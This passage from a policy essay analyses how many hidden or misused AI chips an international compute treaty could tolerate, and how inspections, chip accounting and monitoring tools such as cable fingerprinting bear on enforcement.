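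The next table shows these floors alongside the three example tolerances from the comparison of strict and loose caps. The last two columns give the fewest sites inspectors would have to miss before the hidden chips reached each tolerance.

| Example tolerance | Share of 20.2 million | Missed sites of 10,000 | Missed sites of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, to overtake a frontier frozen at 5 × 10^26 | 0.12% | 3 | 1 |
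| 310,000, to overtake a frontier at 5 × 10^27 | 1.5% | 31 | 4 |
| 630,000, to reach danger at 10^28 | 3.1% | 63 | 7 |

Under the strict cap, one well-hidden site could hold four times the tolerance. To exceed the looser tolerances, a project would need several sites to go undetected, and each extra site gives inspectors another chance to catch it. If, for illustration, inspectors had an even chance of finding each hidden site of 100,000 chips during the year, they would miss a single site half the time, all four sites 6 per cent of the time, and all seven less than 1 per cent of the time. This assumes that the searches are independent, but one informant could expose every site at once, or one blind spot could conceal them all.

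Spreading chips over many sites also makes training harder. According to the same Astral Codex Ten essay, the largest successful training run on widely separated hardware has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. This difficulty lowers u in the formulas and raises the tolerance. But Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the trends that will make thresholds harder to enforce, so drafters shouldn't count on the difficulty lasting.

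A guarantee that no hidden stock exceeds 100,000 chips might satisfy a government that fears only absolute danger, since a project of that size would need more than six years to reach 10^28 if algorithms did not improve. It would be nearly useless to a government that fears being overtaken. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the number of chips needed to reach 10^28 within a year falls from 630,000 to below 100,000 in about 20 months and below 10,000 in less than four years. At that size, inspectors could not reliably find even a single unconcealed site.

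### Plan A's 98.5 per cent

*AI 2040* is more optimistic about accounting than these figures would suggest. According to Scott Alexander's introduction to Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that 98.5 per cent of existing chips could be tracked down. Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Public research has so far matched 78 per cent of chips to an owner, so governments would have to close most of the gap using records and powers that outsiders lack.

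The 1.5 per cent loss is probably a worst case, which would explain why it exceeds the scenario's median estimate that a hidden Chinese project could obtain 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. The median has an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, and 1.5 per cent looks like the top of that interval, rounded up. Alexander uses the figure for a China that has cheated as much as it possibly could. Inspectors might therefore be able to guarantee that they can account for 98.5 per cent of compute while expecting to lose only 0.5 per cent.

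There is also a difference in what the percentages are percentages of. The interval refers to the world's compute, but Alexander writes in one place that at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips would be under American inspection. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 9 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If that share held, and the world had 300 million H100-equivalents when the deal took effect, the numbers would be:

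| Reading | H100-equivalents hidden |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the world's compute (low end) | 300,000 |
| 1.5% of China's compute | 400,000 |
| 0.5% of the world's compute (median) | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% of the world's compute (high end) | 4.2 million |
| 1.5% of the world's compute | 4.5 million |

Only the two smallest fall below the absolute tolerance of 630,000 chips, and the median is more than twice that number. In a world of 300 million chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.8 per cent of them to stay within the tolerance.

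All five fit within the relative measure's tolerance while Plan A's frontier is moving. Its lawful developers progress roughly as fast as 10 million chips would in an open race, by one rough estimate, so a defector would need more than 10 million chips, over 3 per cent of the stock, to gain on them. An accounting rate of 98.5 per cent would be more than enough, since it would leave only 1.5 per cent of the stock unaccounted for. That margin disappears when the scenario's governments pause the frontier in the mid-2030s.

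By then inspectors would have had several more years to look. In the discussion under thezvi's post, one of the scenario's authors estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

### Misuse of chips on the books

A chip doesn't have to be missing to help a defector. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into finding hidden chips, keeping new chips from slipping away, and stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work. The defector's training run adds up FLOP from all three sources, so a treaty has one tolerance to cover them. If H is the number of hidden chips, S the defector's declared stock and m the share of that stock's work that goes to secret training, the treaty holds as long as

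H + m × S < N

China had roughly two million chips at the end of 2025. A government that had declared that many could put 1 per cent of their work into a secret run and gain as much as it would from 20,000 hidden chips. The table gives the share of declared chips' work that would exhaust each tolerance if misused, assuming no chips are hidden.

| Tolerance N | With 2 million declared chips | With 20 million declared chips |
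|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 310,000 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 630,000 | 32% | 3.2% |

Counting chips more carefully would not reduce m. In the physical inspections that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes, visitors count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centres. Inspectors need other tools to learn what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten list measurements of power and network traffic, security features inside the chips, and rerunning a sample of declared jobs to see whether the results match.

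Engineers are still developing these tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The taps would record a short cryptographic fingerprint of everything that passed through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have it checked in a secure facility, so the owner would not have to reveal everything in advance. This is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of an undisclosed job out through those cables. Alexander expects the monitoring technology that Plan A needs to take one or two years to get ready.

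Until then, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify and keep checking that they stay off. This brings m close to zero for those chips, so they expect monitored chips to be an easier problem than hidden ones, even under a low threshold. The owners couldn't use the chips in the meantime.

Drafters would have to decide how to divide the tolerance, N, between hidden chips and misuse of declared ones. Suppose N is 630,000 and inspectors can't rule out 300,000 hidden chips. That leaves 330,000 for misuse, which is 1.7 per cent of the work of 20 million declared chips, or 0.17 per cent of the work of 200 million. If N is 25,000, the possible hidden chips are twelve times the tolerance, and even perfect monitoring of the declared chips would not be enough to meet it.
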